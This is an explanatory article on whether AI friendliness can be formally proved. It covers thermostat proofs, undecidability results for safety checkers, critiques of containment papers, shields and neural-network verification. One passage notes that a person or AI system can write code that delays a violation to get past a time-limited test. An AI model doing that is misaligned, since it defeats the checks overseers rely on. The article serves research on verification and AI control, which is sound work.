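# Provable friendliness in AI: which properties can be formally verified, and which cannot

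## What a proof of friendliness would have to show

In AI safety, friendliness is the property that an AI system's actions are good by human values, in the world and over time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the term into use in the early 2000s. Researchers have argued ever since about whether anyone could prove mathematically that a given system is friendly. Engineers already use formal verification to prove narrower properties of software and computer chips. They write the property in a formal language, and a machine checks a proof that the system has it in every case the assumptions allow, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tried. Friendliness is much harder to prove because the system may learn its values from people, rewrite its own program and act in surroundings that nobody has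 fully described.

Most of the positions in this argument already appear in a short exchange from around 2011. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) lists the questionnaires that Alexander Kruel sent to academics between 2011 and 2013 and published on the discussion site LessWrong. Kruel asked Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, whether it was important to work out how to make AI provably friendly before attempting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Franklin began his answer with "Proofs occur only in mathematics". He had warned that his answers were off the top of his head, so the remark is a poor guide to his considered view.

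Readers who commented under *Stan Franklin on risks from AI* discussed provable friendliness in more detail than he had. One could see how to prove that a program prints "hello world", but argued that a friendly AI would have to take nearly all its values from a messy outside world, in which nobody can prove even that a shop will have shampoo in stock. This commenter compared proving an AI friendly to proving that a system of government will never wreck the economy. A second commenter rejected the analogy, arguing that economists fail because their models contain unknown factors, while an AI's program is a well-defined mathematical object. A third granted that friendliness might be impossible even to define, and listed narrower properties that could be proved. A fourth thought that "friendliness proofs" had always been meant to show that an AI keeps its goal function, which it uses to rank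 outcomes, through any amount of self-improvement, rather than to prove friendliness as such.

Franklin was right, though his remark is less damaging than it seems. Every proof about a physical machine is a proof about a mathematical description of that machine and its surroundings. How much the proof shows about the real machine depends on how much the description includes and how accurate it is.

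### The four parts of a proof

Suppose a thermostat's owner wants a room never to get hotter than 22 °C. The *system* is a small program that reads a sensor once a minute. If the reading is 20 °C or lower, it runs the heater for the next minute; otherwise it leaves the heater off.

The *environment model* is the formal description of everything the proof assumes about the world outside the system. Here it has four clauses: the room starts at 22 °C or below, the sensor is never wrong by more than half a degree, a minute of heating warms the room by at most one degree, and the room does not get warmer while the heater is off.

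The *specification* states, in a formal language, the property to be proved. Here it is Tₙ ≤ 22 for every n, where Tₙ is the true temperature at the n-th reading.

The *deduction* derives the third from the first two, here by induction. The room starts at 22 °C or below. Suppose Tₙ ≤ 22 at some reading. If the heater stays off, Tₙ₊₁ ≤ Tₙ ≤ 22. If it comes on, the reading was at most 20, so the true temperature was at most 20.5, and a minute later it is at most 21.5. The limit holds at the next reading in both cases, so it holds at every reading.

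Breaking the parts one at a time shows what each contributes. Raising the program's threshold to 22 °C makes the deduction fail, because a room at 22 °C with an accurate reading will go to 23 °C. Verification tools for chips report such failures as counterexamples. *Pragmatic Formal Verification of Sequential Error Detection and Correction Codes* describes a tool that takes a model of the design and a list of formal properties, and returns either a proof or a counterexample. With the original threshold, the deduction is valid, but afternoon sun can still heat the room to 25 °C because the environment model doesn't include it. The specification also has gaps. A thermostat that never switches the heater on meets the specification while the occupants freeze, and so does one that lets the temperature peak briefly between two readings.

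The induction, written out line by line, is a *certificate*, a finite piece of evidence for a property that a simple program can check without trusting whoever produced it. Finding a proof may take great skill, but checking this one takes only arithmetic. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro base an approach to AI safety on that difference. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that people can demand safety proofs even from inscrutable AI systems, since cheap and reliable hardware can check the proofs whether or not the AI is trustworthy. In *Provably Safe AI* (2025), Tegmark reported that AI-generated code passed formal verification 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. He said the verification program was about 300 lines of Python. The failures waste effort but do no harm, because the checker rejects them. A mistake in the checker itself would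 be far more serious, because it could let a faulty proof through.

A *sound* checker never approves something that lacks the property, and a *complete* one approves everything that has it. Suppose a manufacturer wants to approve thermostats with other thresholds. Since the true temperature can be half a degree above the reading and a minute of heating can add a degree, a threshold is safe exactly when it is 20.5 °C or lower. A checker that approves thresholds up to 20 is sound but incomplete, because it rejects a safe threshold of 20.3. One that approves thresholds up to 21 is complete but unsound, because it approves 20.8, with which the room can reach 22.3. A cut-off at 20.5 is both sound and complete, which is possible because these thermostats are so simple. For arbitrary programs, computability theory usually rules out having both. Where safety is at stake, soundness is the better choice,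 because an incomplete checker only rejects some good designs.

The remaining part is the *trusted base*, which is the hardware, software and assumptions that the proof depends on but does not cover. For the thermostat, it includes the program that checked the certificate, the compiler, the chip, the relay that cuts the heater's power, and all four clauses of the environment model. If the relay's contacts weld shut, the room overheats even though the theorem is still true.

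### Two readings of "provably friendly"

"Provably friendly" can refer to a theorem about an AI's program alone or to one about the program's effects on the world. The commenter who called an AI a well-defined mathematical object was right about the program, but a proof about its effects also requires a model of the world. For example, a thermostat's code can be proved to switch the heater on only when the reading is 20 °C or lower, whatever the weather. A proof that the room never passes 22 °C has to include the weather in the model.

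A proof of friendliness could mean a proof about the AI's behaviour in the world or one about its internal structure. A proof about behaviour needs a specification of what is good by human values, and an environment model that includes the people who hold those values and everything else the AI's actions affect. A proof about internal structure might show that every *successor* (the program an agent becomes, or builds, when it modifies itself) ranks outcomes by the same goal function as the original. Its environment model has to cover little more than the computer on which the program runs.

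Critics have often accused Yudkowsky of promising a proof about the world. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, addressed this accusation in MIRI's 2013 *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. He could not find anywhere that Yudkowsky had used the phrase "provably friendly", and supposed that Yudkowsky would have meant proofs about internal structure. In October 2014, Muehlhauser added several passages that a reader had sent him. In an October 2008 post, Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" without saying what he meant, and in a comment that month he described a Friendly AI that "provably correctly" improves itself. In December 2008, he wrote that programmers with a strong insight into intelligence should create a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", and that he could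 see no other way to hit such a narrow target.

Except in the one passage he left unexplained, then, "provably" describes changes to the program, not outcomes in the world. This supports the fourth commenter's view. Others independently arrived at a similar framing. In *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel preferred to ask how a system could keep its initial goals while revising itself, and he called such a system "provably steadfast".

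Yudkowsky explained most clearly why he wanted proof in a September 2005 mailing-list message, which Muehlhauser also reproduces. He wrote that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct unaided within the age of the universe, but that a machine can verify the whole proof once people choose the lemmas (the intermediate results). He did not claim that the result would be certain, since no one can prove that the axioms are consistent. Proof appealed to him because, if the axioms are consistent, "there are no independent sources of failure," and a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten.

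An AI that rewrites itself many times needs a very low chance of catastrophic error in each rewrite to stay safe. If each rewrite carries an independent chance p of such an error, the AI gets through n rewrites unharmed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a thousand, that is about 37% after a thousand rewrites and less than one in 20,000 after ten thousand. Keeping the total risk over ten thousand rewrites below 1% requires p of about one in a million. Testing could in principle get p that low, but 95% confidence would take roughly three million tests without a failure for each rewrite. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 post announcing a draft paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, argues that statistical testing does not suit changes that could corrupt the AI's goals, and that something like mathematical proof might, at least while the changes take place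 inside the highly deterministic environment of a computer chip.

The 2013 post also requires the axioms to be true, because consistency is not enough for this purpose. "With the heater off, the room does not get warmer" is consistent with the rest of the thermostat's model but false in any room with a sunny window. Proof removes the new risk that each rewrite would add, but not the risk that all the successors share if an axiom is false or the goal function was wrong from the start. If the original goal is wrong, a perfect proof of goal preservation ensures that every successor keeps it.

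### Why no proof gives certainty

Muehlhauser gave two reasons why nobody can build an AGI that is provably friendly in the strongest sense. People can never be wholly certain that the formal specification captures everything they care about, or that the formal reasoning contains no error. He took both reasons from cryptography, where attackers have broken schemes that their designers called provably secure. The formal requirements in that field include assumptions about what an attacker can do and see, so his first reason also covers a faulty model of the environment. He expected this first problem to be much worse for friendliness than for security, because specifying friendliness involves a good deal of philosophy, and people are bad at philosophy.

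The importance of the second reason depends on how often proofs are wrong, and there is little data on this. *Making Math More Rigorous* (Lamport, 2022) estimates that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain significant errors. The estimate is based on 84 public reviews by one algebraist, George Bergman. He reported serious errors in 28 of them, and in 11 of those 28 he reported that a claimed result was false.

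Bernstein (2025), in *The error rate of algorithm analyses*, found this evidence weak. The papers sent to Bergman were all in his own speciality and may not have been a representative sample, and Lamport published no list of the errors. The evidence for a low error rate is also weak. In almost every area of mathematics, well under 1% of papers have a published erratum, but that counts only mistakes that were found and corrected. Serious errors can also appear in prestigious journals. Bernstein's examples include a 1999 paper in the *Annals of Mathematics* that was withdrawn eight years later with the admission that nobody knew whether its Theorem A was true.

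A theorem can be true even if its proof is flawed. *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks* recounts that David Hilbert found gaps in Euclid's proofs that readers had missed, but the theorems were still true. By Bergman's figures, about 13% of the papers contained a false result, while a third contained a serious error of some kind. This is less reassuring for an engineer than for a mathematician, because an engineer has no good reason to rely on a safety claim once its proof has failed, even if the claim happens to be true.

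All these figures are for proofs that people wrote and other people read, if anyone read them. Machine checking, which Yudkowsky had in mind in 2005, removes most of these errors. The checker itself may have a bug, which is why a short checker is worth having, and machine checking does not detect errors in the specification.

Muehlhauser makes a modest case for seeking proofs anyway. Other things being equal, a proof gives more confidence and precision than any other method, and it can be used alongside testing. (Donald Knuth made the converse point in a 1977 classroom note, warning readers about bugs in an algorithm he had "only proved correct, not tried".) The proof doesn't have to cover a whole AGI. Muehlhauser suggests that early systems might have a layered design in which only the top control layer can be formally verified. He also writes that a friendly AI might work if we prove it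 correct, and that if we don't, "it definitely won't work". His article doesn't support "definitely", but it does support using proof wherever a property can be stated precisely enough, given how much would depend on such a system.

### The narrower properties

The third commenter under Franklin's interview gave much the same advice, to prove as much as possible even if some parts resist formal proof. That commenter listed five properties, and the fourth commenter's remark about goal functions adds a sixth. The third commenter thought the last two properties below would have to wait for a more detailed understanding of metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true.

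- Correct behaviour on special cases that are simpler than the world as a whole.
- Absence of certain classes of security holes.
- Resilience to hardware errors, such as a single flipped bit in memory.
- Preservation of the goal function from an agent to its successor, to the successor's successor, and so on, which the literature calls *tiling*.
- Aggregation of many people's values in a way that stays stable in spite of outliers.
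- Accurate reports, in the system's own debugging output, of the values it has learned.

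## What computability theory rules out and what it allows

The thermostat checker with its cut-off at 20.5 °C approved every safe thermostat and no unsafe one. Nobody can write a checker that does as well for programs in general, because of a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936 about a simpler-looking problem, that of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. This *halting problem* is *undecidable*, meaning that no program answers it correctly, in finite time, in every case.

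Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether a program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. The second program loops forever if the checker's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When the second program is given its own text, either answer is wrong, so the checker cannot exist.

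We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. But no procedure can correctly identify every program that runs forever. If one existed, we could run it alongside the program in question, and we would know whether the program halts from which of the two finished. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result about whether programs stop to program behaviour in general. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can determine for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, but it does cover safety properties that concern what a program does.

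### A program that is safe only if a puzzle has no solution

The preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies these results to an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper who must decide from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has unlimited time and knows the rule, which is that a program must never perform one forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle pictures this operation as opening a safe.

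For any machine M and input w, we can write a program that first simulates M on w, isolated so that nothing in the simulation can touch the safe, and then opens the safe. If M halts on w, the simulation ends and the safe opens. Otherwise, the simulation runs forever and the safe stays shut. The program is therefore safe exactly when M never halts on w, so a checker that could decide safety for every program would solve the halting problem.

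Giving the gatekeeper unlimited time does not help. A procedure that eventually approved every safe program, and never an unsafe one, could be used to eventually identify every machine that runs forever, and no procedure can do that. Requiring certificates of safety doesn't avoid this limit, because if every safe program had a certificate the gatekeeper could check, it could eventually approve them all by trying every possible certificate in turn.

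Proving a program safe can require proving a famous conjecture. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a short, readable program that checks the even numbers in order and opens the safe if it finds a counterexample. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program will pass any feasible test run. One run checked every even number up to 2,000,004, and the safe stayed closed. A control program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, opened the safe at step 1,001.

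Somebody may prove Goldbach's conjecture next year, and the proof would serve as a certificate for this program. Undecidability means that no single method works for the whole class of programs, but it does not rule out a proof for any particular one.

### Which rules evidence can confirm

When a program violates a prohibition, the number of the step at which the safe opens is a certificate that anyone can check by running the program that far. Compliance has no certificate in general, because however long the program has run, its next step might open the safe.

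Two other common kinds of rule are harder to verify. Confidentiality, in Pérez-Acle's version, requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two values a secret has. Consider a program that publishes "0" at once if the secret is 0, but first searches for the solution to a puzzle if the secret is 1, and publishes "0" only after finding it. This program leaks the secret exactly when the puzzle has no solution, because the search then never ends and the second report stays empty. No finite wait can confirm the leak, since the missing output might only be late. Compliance is just as hard to confirm, because a program that searches for a solution and then publishes the secret keeps the rule exactly when no solution exists. These results assume an observer who sees what the program publishes, but not when it publishes or whether it has stopped.

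The third rule is that every request must eventually get an answer. A program that answers only after solving a puzzle breaks this rule exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Another program works on the puzzle for n steps when it receives request number n, then hangs if it has found a solution and answers otherwise. This program follows the rule exactly when the puzzle has no solution. No general method can confirm that a puzzle has no solution, so none can confirm every violation of the rule or every case of compliance.

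A general theorem underlies all three cases. Evidence can confirm that a system has followed a rule about visible behaviour only if a finite record of events can settle the question permanently. "Publishes a signed attestation before acting" is a rule of this kind, and Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules for AI agents to use that form where they can. Rules containing "never" or "always eventually" do not have this form. Friendliness, which requires an AI's actions to be good over time, would involve many rules of both kinds.

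Every sound set of rules for certifying safety also fails to certify some safe program of about its own size. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and, if it finds one, takes the forbidden action of opening the safe. If the rules certified the program, it would be unsafe and the rules would be unsound. Sound rules therefore never certify it, so it searches forever and never opens the safe. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of four sound checkers. Each was as long as its checker plus about 940 characters of fixed code.

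### Deadlines and partial lists

A time limit makes all three rules decidable. A checker can find out whether a program opens the safe within T steps by running it in isolation for T steps. No checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. For any checker, there is a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act within T steps, the verdict is wrong. On standard models of a computer, a checker that is always right must therefore run for at least a fixed fraction of T steps on some programs, and those programs can be very short.

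Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, with budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the full budget was right every time. The other seven were wrong at every budget about the program written to defeat them. One of these seven ran the program for half the budget, and another scanned the code for the forbidden instruction.

The same theorem limits what can be checked in practice on real computers, even though their finite memory makes the question decidable in principle. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it hasn't opened the safe after that many steps, it has started to repeat itself and never will. But 300 bits of memory already allow about 10⁹⁰ states, and the worst-case running time of an infallible checker grows in proportion to the number of states.

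The more useful result concerns a gatekeeper that must admit the programs people need and refuse those that break the rule, but may admit or refuse any other safe program. The gatekeeper can always reach a verdict and meet both requirements exactly when some decidable set contains every needed program and no rule-breaking one. A set is decidable if a program can always determine in finite time whether a candidate belongs to it. For example, if the needed programs are those that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognize them by reading their code.

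Engineers already work this way. The verifier for eBPF, a system for running small programs inside an operating system's core, admits only programs that it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. In the terms of the previous section, it gives up completeness to keep soundness. A crude list can exclude many safe programs. When Pérez-Acle classified every possible machine with three, four and five states, the simplest list for the safe-opening rule ("contains no forbidden operation") admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A better list could have admitted them all, since machines this small can be classified exactly.

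### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

Worst-case theorems don't show how common bad cases are. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested whether running them for a limited time would expose the unsafe ones. Only 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test caught every unsafe program of length 4 but missed 30.2% of those of length 24. A 32-step test missed 0.2% at that length, and tests of 128 or more steps missed none at any length.

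The test for confidentiality, by contrast, still wrongly rejected a small share of programs no matter how long it ran, up to 0.37% at the greatest lengths. In the longest runs, every wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds, so the two outputs never matched when the test compared them.

These figures are reassuring about accidental misbehavior, because a random program that misbehaves usually does so early. They provide little evidence about code that a person or an AI system has written to get past a test, because delaying a violation takes only a counter and a loop. Pérez-Acle therefore calls the obstruction "adversarial, not typical", and does not offer the simulations as estimates for deployed agents.

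### Larger claims about AI

Pérez-Acle takes the puzzle construction from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, who drew a much bigger conclusion from it in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), published in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. They show that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. To apply this to a superintelligent machine, they assume that the machine can simulate any program, that its input (the state of the world) can include any program's input, and that its language contains at least one harmful operation.

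Alfonseca and colleagues' proof about arbitrary programs is correct, but their conclusion about containment depends on an unusual definition. They count a machine as containable only if some control program blocks it when it would do harm and lets it act in every other case. A program that blocked everything would contain the machine in the ordinary sense but fail this definition, as would one that allowed only actions proven harmless. They infer that any practical method must accept a small but positive rate of error, but under the theorem all of these errors could be refusals of harmless actions.

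The inference from "can simulate any program" to "may do what any program does" is also doubtful. An interpreter with no connection to the safe can run any code without opening it, and the puzzle construction itself relies on a simulation sealed off in this way.

Two preprints from 2026, neither peer-reviewed, claim still more. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that a system general enough to count as AGI must be able to compute anything computable, and that no algorithm can therefore certify its safety. The paper's main result is that no verifier for such systems can be sound, complete and fast enough to use. This is true of a verifier for the whole class, and the usual solution is to give up completeness, as eBPF does. The paper also applies Rice's theorem to whether a system stays safe after modifying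 itself, assuming that a program that never answers counts as unsafe. As stated, that result does not cover prohibitions, because a program that never answers never violates them.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes one interaction with an AI system as a string x, which contains the input, the output and the policy that the output must obey. P(x) means "the output obeys the policy". The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, so a patternless string has high complexity. Hasan proves that, for any fixed sound set of axioms and any large enough n, the combined statement "P(x) and K(x) > n" cannot be proved from those axioms for any x.

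The argument goes back to Gregory Chaitin in 1974. Suppose there were a proof that K(x) > n for some particular x and a large n. A short program could search all possible proofs until it found such a proof and then print its x. Apart from a fixed part, the program need only contain the number n, which takes about log n bits. So x would have a description much shorter than n bits, which contradicts K(x) > n.

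This does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant interactions above a given complexity, because a verifier has to prove only P(x), not anything about K(x). Suppose the policy is that the first bit of the string, which stands for "brake", must be 1. Half of all strings comply, which satisfies the paper's assumption that compliant strings are plentiful. Many of them are as patternless as strings can be, but a verifier can prove that each one complies by reading one bit. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to every output instead of relying on a general verifier. If the conclusion were right, it would rule out that remedy too, because whatever checks the proofs would also work from a fixed set of axioms.

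### Designing systems for verification

The main reply to all these arguments is that engineers only need to verify the particular programs they write, and they can write them so that verification is easier. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. It adds that an AI could be built so that it does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

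Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author on *Provably safe systems*, agrees and suggests a practical approach. If nobody can predict how long a search will take, he says, the designer should give it a time limit and a safe fallback, then prove that the combination has the desired property. He accepts that current methods are unlikely to verify a large language model directly. For such models he relies on the proof checking from that paper, in which a gatekeeper holds back each solution until its proof passes.

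In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) develop the reply for neural networks. An ordinary network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations, so it always stops. If its input has L bits, one could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and submit each output to a "judge", a program that approves or rejects it. But even a ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white picture has about 10³⁰ versions, too many to test, so they prefer to have the judge filter each output as it appears. If the judge rejects one, the system substitutes a harmless output approved in advance. This works for any model that always stops, however obscure its inner workings.

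The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty. The guarantee also covers only one output at a time. An AI agent runs the network in a loop, which may never stop, and a series of individually acceptable outputs may be unacceptable together. To ensure that the agent halts, they propose a step counter that forces it into a final state. The peer-reviewed version is confidently titled *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), but in the more modest preprint they acknowledge that making alignment decidable does not solve it.

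Knowing that a program always halts doesn't make its safety decidable. Consider a program that reads a number n, works on a puzzle for n steps, opens the safe if it has found a solution, and then stops. It stops on every input, but deciding whether any input opens the safe is equivalent to the halting problem. Melo and colleagues avoid this by fixing the length of the input, which for an agent means limiting the total amount it will ever read. An agent that takes 1,000 steps and reads 100 bits at each step has 2^100,000 possible histories. That is too many to check one by one, so someone has to find a proof that covers them all.

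Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system is not enough, because an AI that modifies itself may become any of infinitely many others. Boris Trakhtenbrot showed in 1950 that no procedure can even list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. This again rules out a method that works for every statement, but it doesn't rule out proofs of particular statements. For example, the thermostat proof covered infinitely many readings with a single induction.

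Computability theory therefore does not forbid verified AI. Whether people can build the systems they want in a verifiable form is a separate question, and it is hardest for systems whose workings nobody designed, such as trained neural networks. A programmer usually has some reason for thinking that a program works, which a formal proof can spell out, but training produces a network's weights without supplying such a reason. An agent that continually writes new programs can still work under a rule that each must have a proof, but it loses every useful program for which it cannot find one.

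### Whether every true safety property has a proof

Omohundro has also defended his approach by making a stronger claim. He argues that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, if a system has a safety property, a formal proof of that property exists. If so, the lack of a proof would mean either that nobody had looked hard enough or that the system was unsafe.

The results above imply that no single fixed set of true axioms can prove every safe program safe. If one could, a gatekeeper could try all proofs in turn and would eventually approve every safe program and no others. The puzzle construction shows that no gatekeeper can do this.

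In 1929, Kurt Gödel proved the completeness theorem for first-order logic, the standard logic for formal proofs. By this theorem, a statement can be proved from a set of axioms exactly when it is true in every *model* of the axioms, meaning every mathematical structure that satisfies them. A program's actual run takes place in only one of these structures, where the steps are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Gumbau Mezquita explains that first-order axioms cannot single out the ordinary numbers, because they always have other, "non-standard" models with elements larger than every ordinary number. Second-order logic can single them out, but it has no complete proof system.

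Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in the usual axioms of arithmetic and opens the safe if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, as nearly all mathematicians assume, the safe stays shut forever. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931), consistent axioms of this strength cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the safe stays shut. This is compatible with the completeness theorem, which implies that the safe does open in some non-standard model, at a "step" that comes after every ordinary step and that no real computer will ever reach. Stronger axioms can prove the program safe, but the same construction gives another program that those axioms cannot prove safe.

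Omohundro's claim holds for properties with a time limit. If a program will not open the safe in its first million steps, a record of those steps proves it. The claim also holds for machines with finite memory, though the proof may be far too long to write down. In other cases, his practical advice is still sound without the theorem. For example, the Goldbach program is very probably safe but has no known proof of safety, and a gatekeeper who refuses to run it loses almost nothing.

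## Proving correct behaviour on special cases

Researchers have approached the first of the narrower properties, correct behaviour on special cases, in two ways. Some use a world small enough to describe completely, and prove that a plan is the best possible one there. Others prove that a trained neural network behaves correctly on every input in a limited region.

### A world with two states

Suppose a machine is always in one of two states, A and B. In A, it can stay for a reward of 1 or move to B for a reward of 0. In B, it can only stay, for a reward of 2. The goal function is the discounted sum of all future rewards, in which a reward n steps away is multiplied by 0.9ⁿ. Researchers call this kind of world a *Markov decision process*. Its description lists every state, action and reward, and the probability of each outcome. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions.

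The value of a state is the most that any policy can collect from there. Staying in B yields 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20. From A, staying forever yields 10, while moving at once yields 0.9 × 20 = 18. The values are therefore 18 for A and 20 for B.

Anyone can check these two numbers without knowing how the solver found them. Each action gives one inequality. The value of a state must be at least the action's reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next state:

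- Staying in A: 18 ≥ 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2
- Moving from A to B: 18 ≥ 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18
- Staying in B: 20 ≥ 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20

These are the Bellman inequalities, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. If we apply them repeatedly along any sequence of actions, the discounted rewards of the first n steps plus 0.9ⁿ times the value of the last state never exceed the value of the starting state. So no policy can collect more than 18 from A or 20 from B. The last two lines are equalities, so moving to B and staying there collects exactly those amounts. The proof needs the equalities as well as the inequalities. The values 19 and 20 also satisfy all three inequalities, but no action in A gives equality, so 19 is only an upper limit.

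The pair (18, 20) is a certificate in the sense of the thermostat proof, and checking such a pair can catch a solver's mistakes. A common algorithm, *value iteration*, starts with zero for every state and repeatedly replaces each value with the highest available sum of reward and discounted next value. After two rounds, the values are 1.9 for A and 3.8 for B. Staying in A still appears better at that point, because the second round gave 1.9 for staying and 1.8 for moving. Moving takes the lead only in the third round, and the values come within 0.01 of the correct ones after 73 rounds. A solver that stopped after two rounds would choose the wrong action, but its values would fail the check because 3.8 is less than 2 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 5.42.

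Researchers have also proved the algorithms themselves correct. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) gives machine-checked proofs that value iteration and a related method, policy iteration, work on every finite Markov decision process with a discount. Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program that checks the proofs people write in it. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains that only a small kernel in Isabelle can create theorems. A bug in the tools around the kernel can cause an error message but not a false theorem, so the proofs can be trusted without trusting those tools.

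Realistic worlds have too many states to list. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a machine already give about a billion combinations. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) deals with *factored* processes, which describe each state by variables of this kind. The method relies on linear programming, which finds the best solution to a set of linear inequalities. The paper verifies a checker for the linear-programming solver's answers, rather than the solver itself, and proves the rest of the algorithm correct. A checker is enough because an answer can be checked with arithmetic alone. In the two-state problem, for example, the answer to check is 18 and 20, the smallest values that satisfy the three inequalities.

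### Risk and shields

The optimal policy for a reward can still be dangerous. Suppose that every step in B carries a 1% chance of a permanent breakdown, after which the machine earns nothing. The value of B falls to about 18.3, and moving there from A is worth about 16.5. Staying in A is worth only 10, so the optimal policy still moves to B. The machine is certain to break down there eventually, but discounting makes that distant loss too small to change the decision.

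*Probabilistic model checking* reveals such risks. Given a Markov decision process, it computes the highest or lowest probability of an event over all policies. Here it would give a 63% chance of breakdown within 100 steps of reaching B, and a 0% chance for a machine that stays in A.

A *shield* uses this kind of analysis to filter an agent's actions, blocking any that could take the system out of a set of states proved safe. An algorithm finds this set by starting with every state except the bad ones, then repeatedly removing any state in which every action might lead outside the set, until nothing changes. In the example, the broken state is excluded at the start. B is removed next, because its only action risks a breakdown. A remains because staying there is safe, so the shield lets the machine stay in A and blocks the move to B.

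The proof concerns only the shield and the environment model, so the agent behind the shield can be a neural network that nobody understands. The shield reduces the reward from 16.5 to 10. A probabilistic shield is less strict and blocks only actions whose risk exceeds some limit. If the limit were a 5% chance of breakdown within five steps in B, the shield would allow the move, since that chance is 4.9%.

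Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, built both kinds of shield for simulated cars, to prevent collisions with other road users. Real sensor data arrives late, so he extended the ordinary shield to handle delay. If the car's position arrives one step late, the shield must consider every position the car may have reached since then, and approve only actions that are safe from all of them. For automated valet parking he used a probabilistic shield, computed from models of the car and a pedestrian. He reports that tests in realistic driving simulators supported the use of both kinds.

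But a simulator is also a model, so these tests can't reveal what the models of cars and pedestrians leave out. The proof doesn't cover a child who runs faster than the modelled pedestrian. Cano Córdoba also designed shields that enforce fairness between groups in a series of decisions, while changing as few decisions as possible. These shields come closer to human values, but someone still has to choose the formula for fairness.

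### Every input in a region

Nobody can list all the inputs to a network that reads camera images or sensor data. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the usual verification problem as showing that no input from a given continuous set makes a given network produce an output from a given set of unsafe outputs.

Most of the networks that researchers verify consist of weighted sums and a simple function, ReLU(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with two such units:

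f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays at 1, so the true range is [0, 1]. *Bound propagation* estimates the range without trying individual inputs, by passing limits from layer to layer. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, places the first unit in [0, 2] and the second in [0, 1], so their difference must lie between 0 − 1 and 2 − 0, or in [−1, 2]. These limits are sound, since every real output is inside them, but they are loose because they pair the largest value of one unit with the smallest value of the other, and no single x produces both.

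Splitting the problem at x = 1 gives the exact output range, [0, 1]. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit is always 0 and the first lies in [0, 1], so the output does too. For x between 1 and 2, both units are active, and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. This cancellation works only if the verifier keeps the formulas x and x − 1 for the two units. With intervals alone, it would get [0, 2] for the right-hand half and would have to split that half into ten pieces just to prove that the output never exceeds 1.1.

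*Branch-and-bound* makes this a general procedure. The verifier computes bounds, and if they are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem and bounds each part. It can split the range of inputs or treat the "active" and "inactive" states of a ReLU unit as separate cases. The best tools also replace intervals with sloping lines. On [0, 2], the second unit lies between x − 1 and x/2, so f(x) is at most x − (x − 1) = 1 and at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative. That gives [0, 1] without a split. Larger networks need both techniques, because the linear bounds get looser with each layer.

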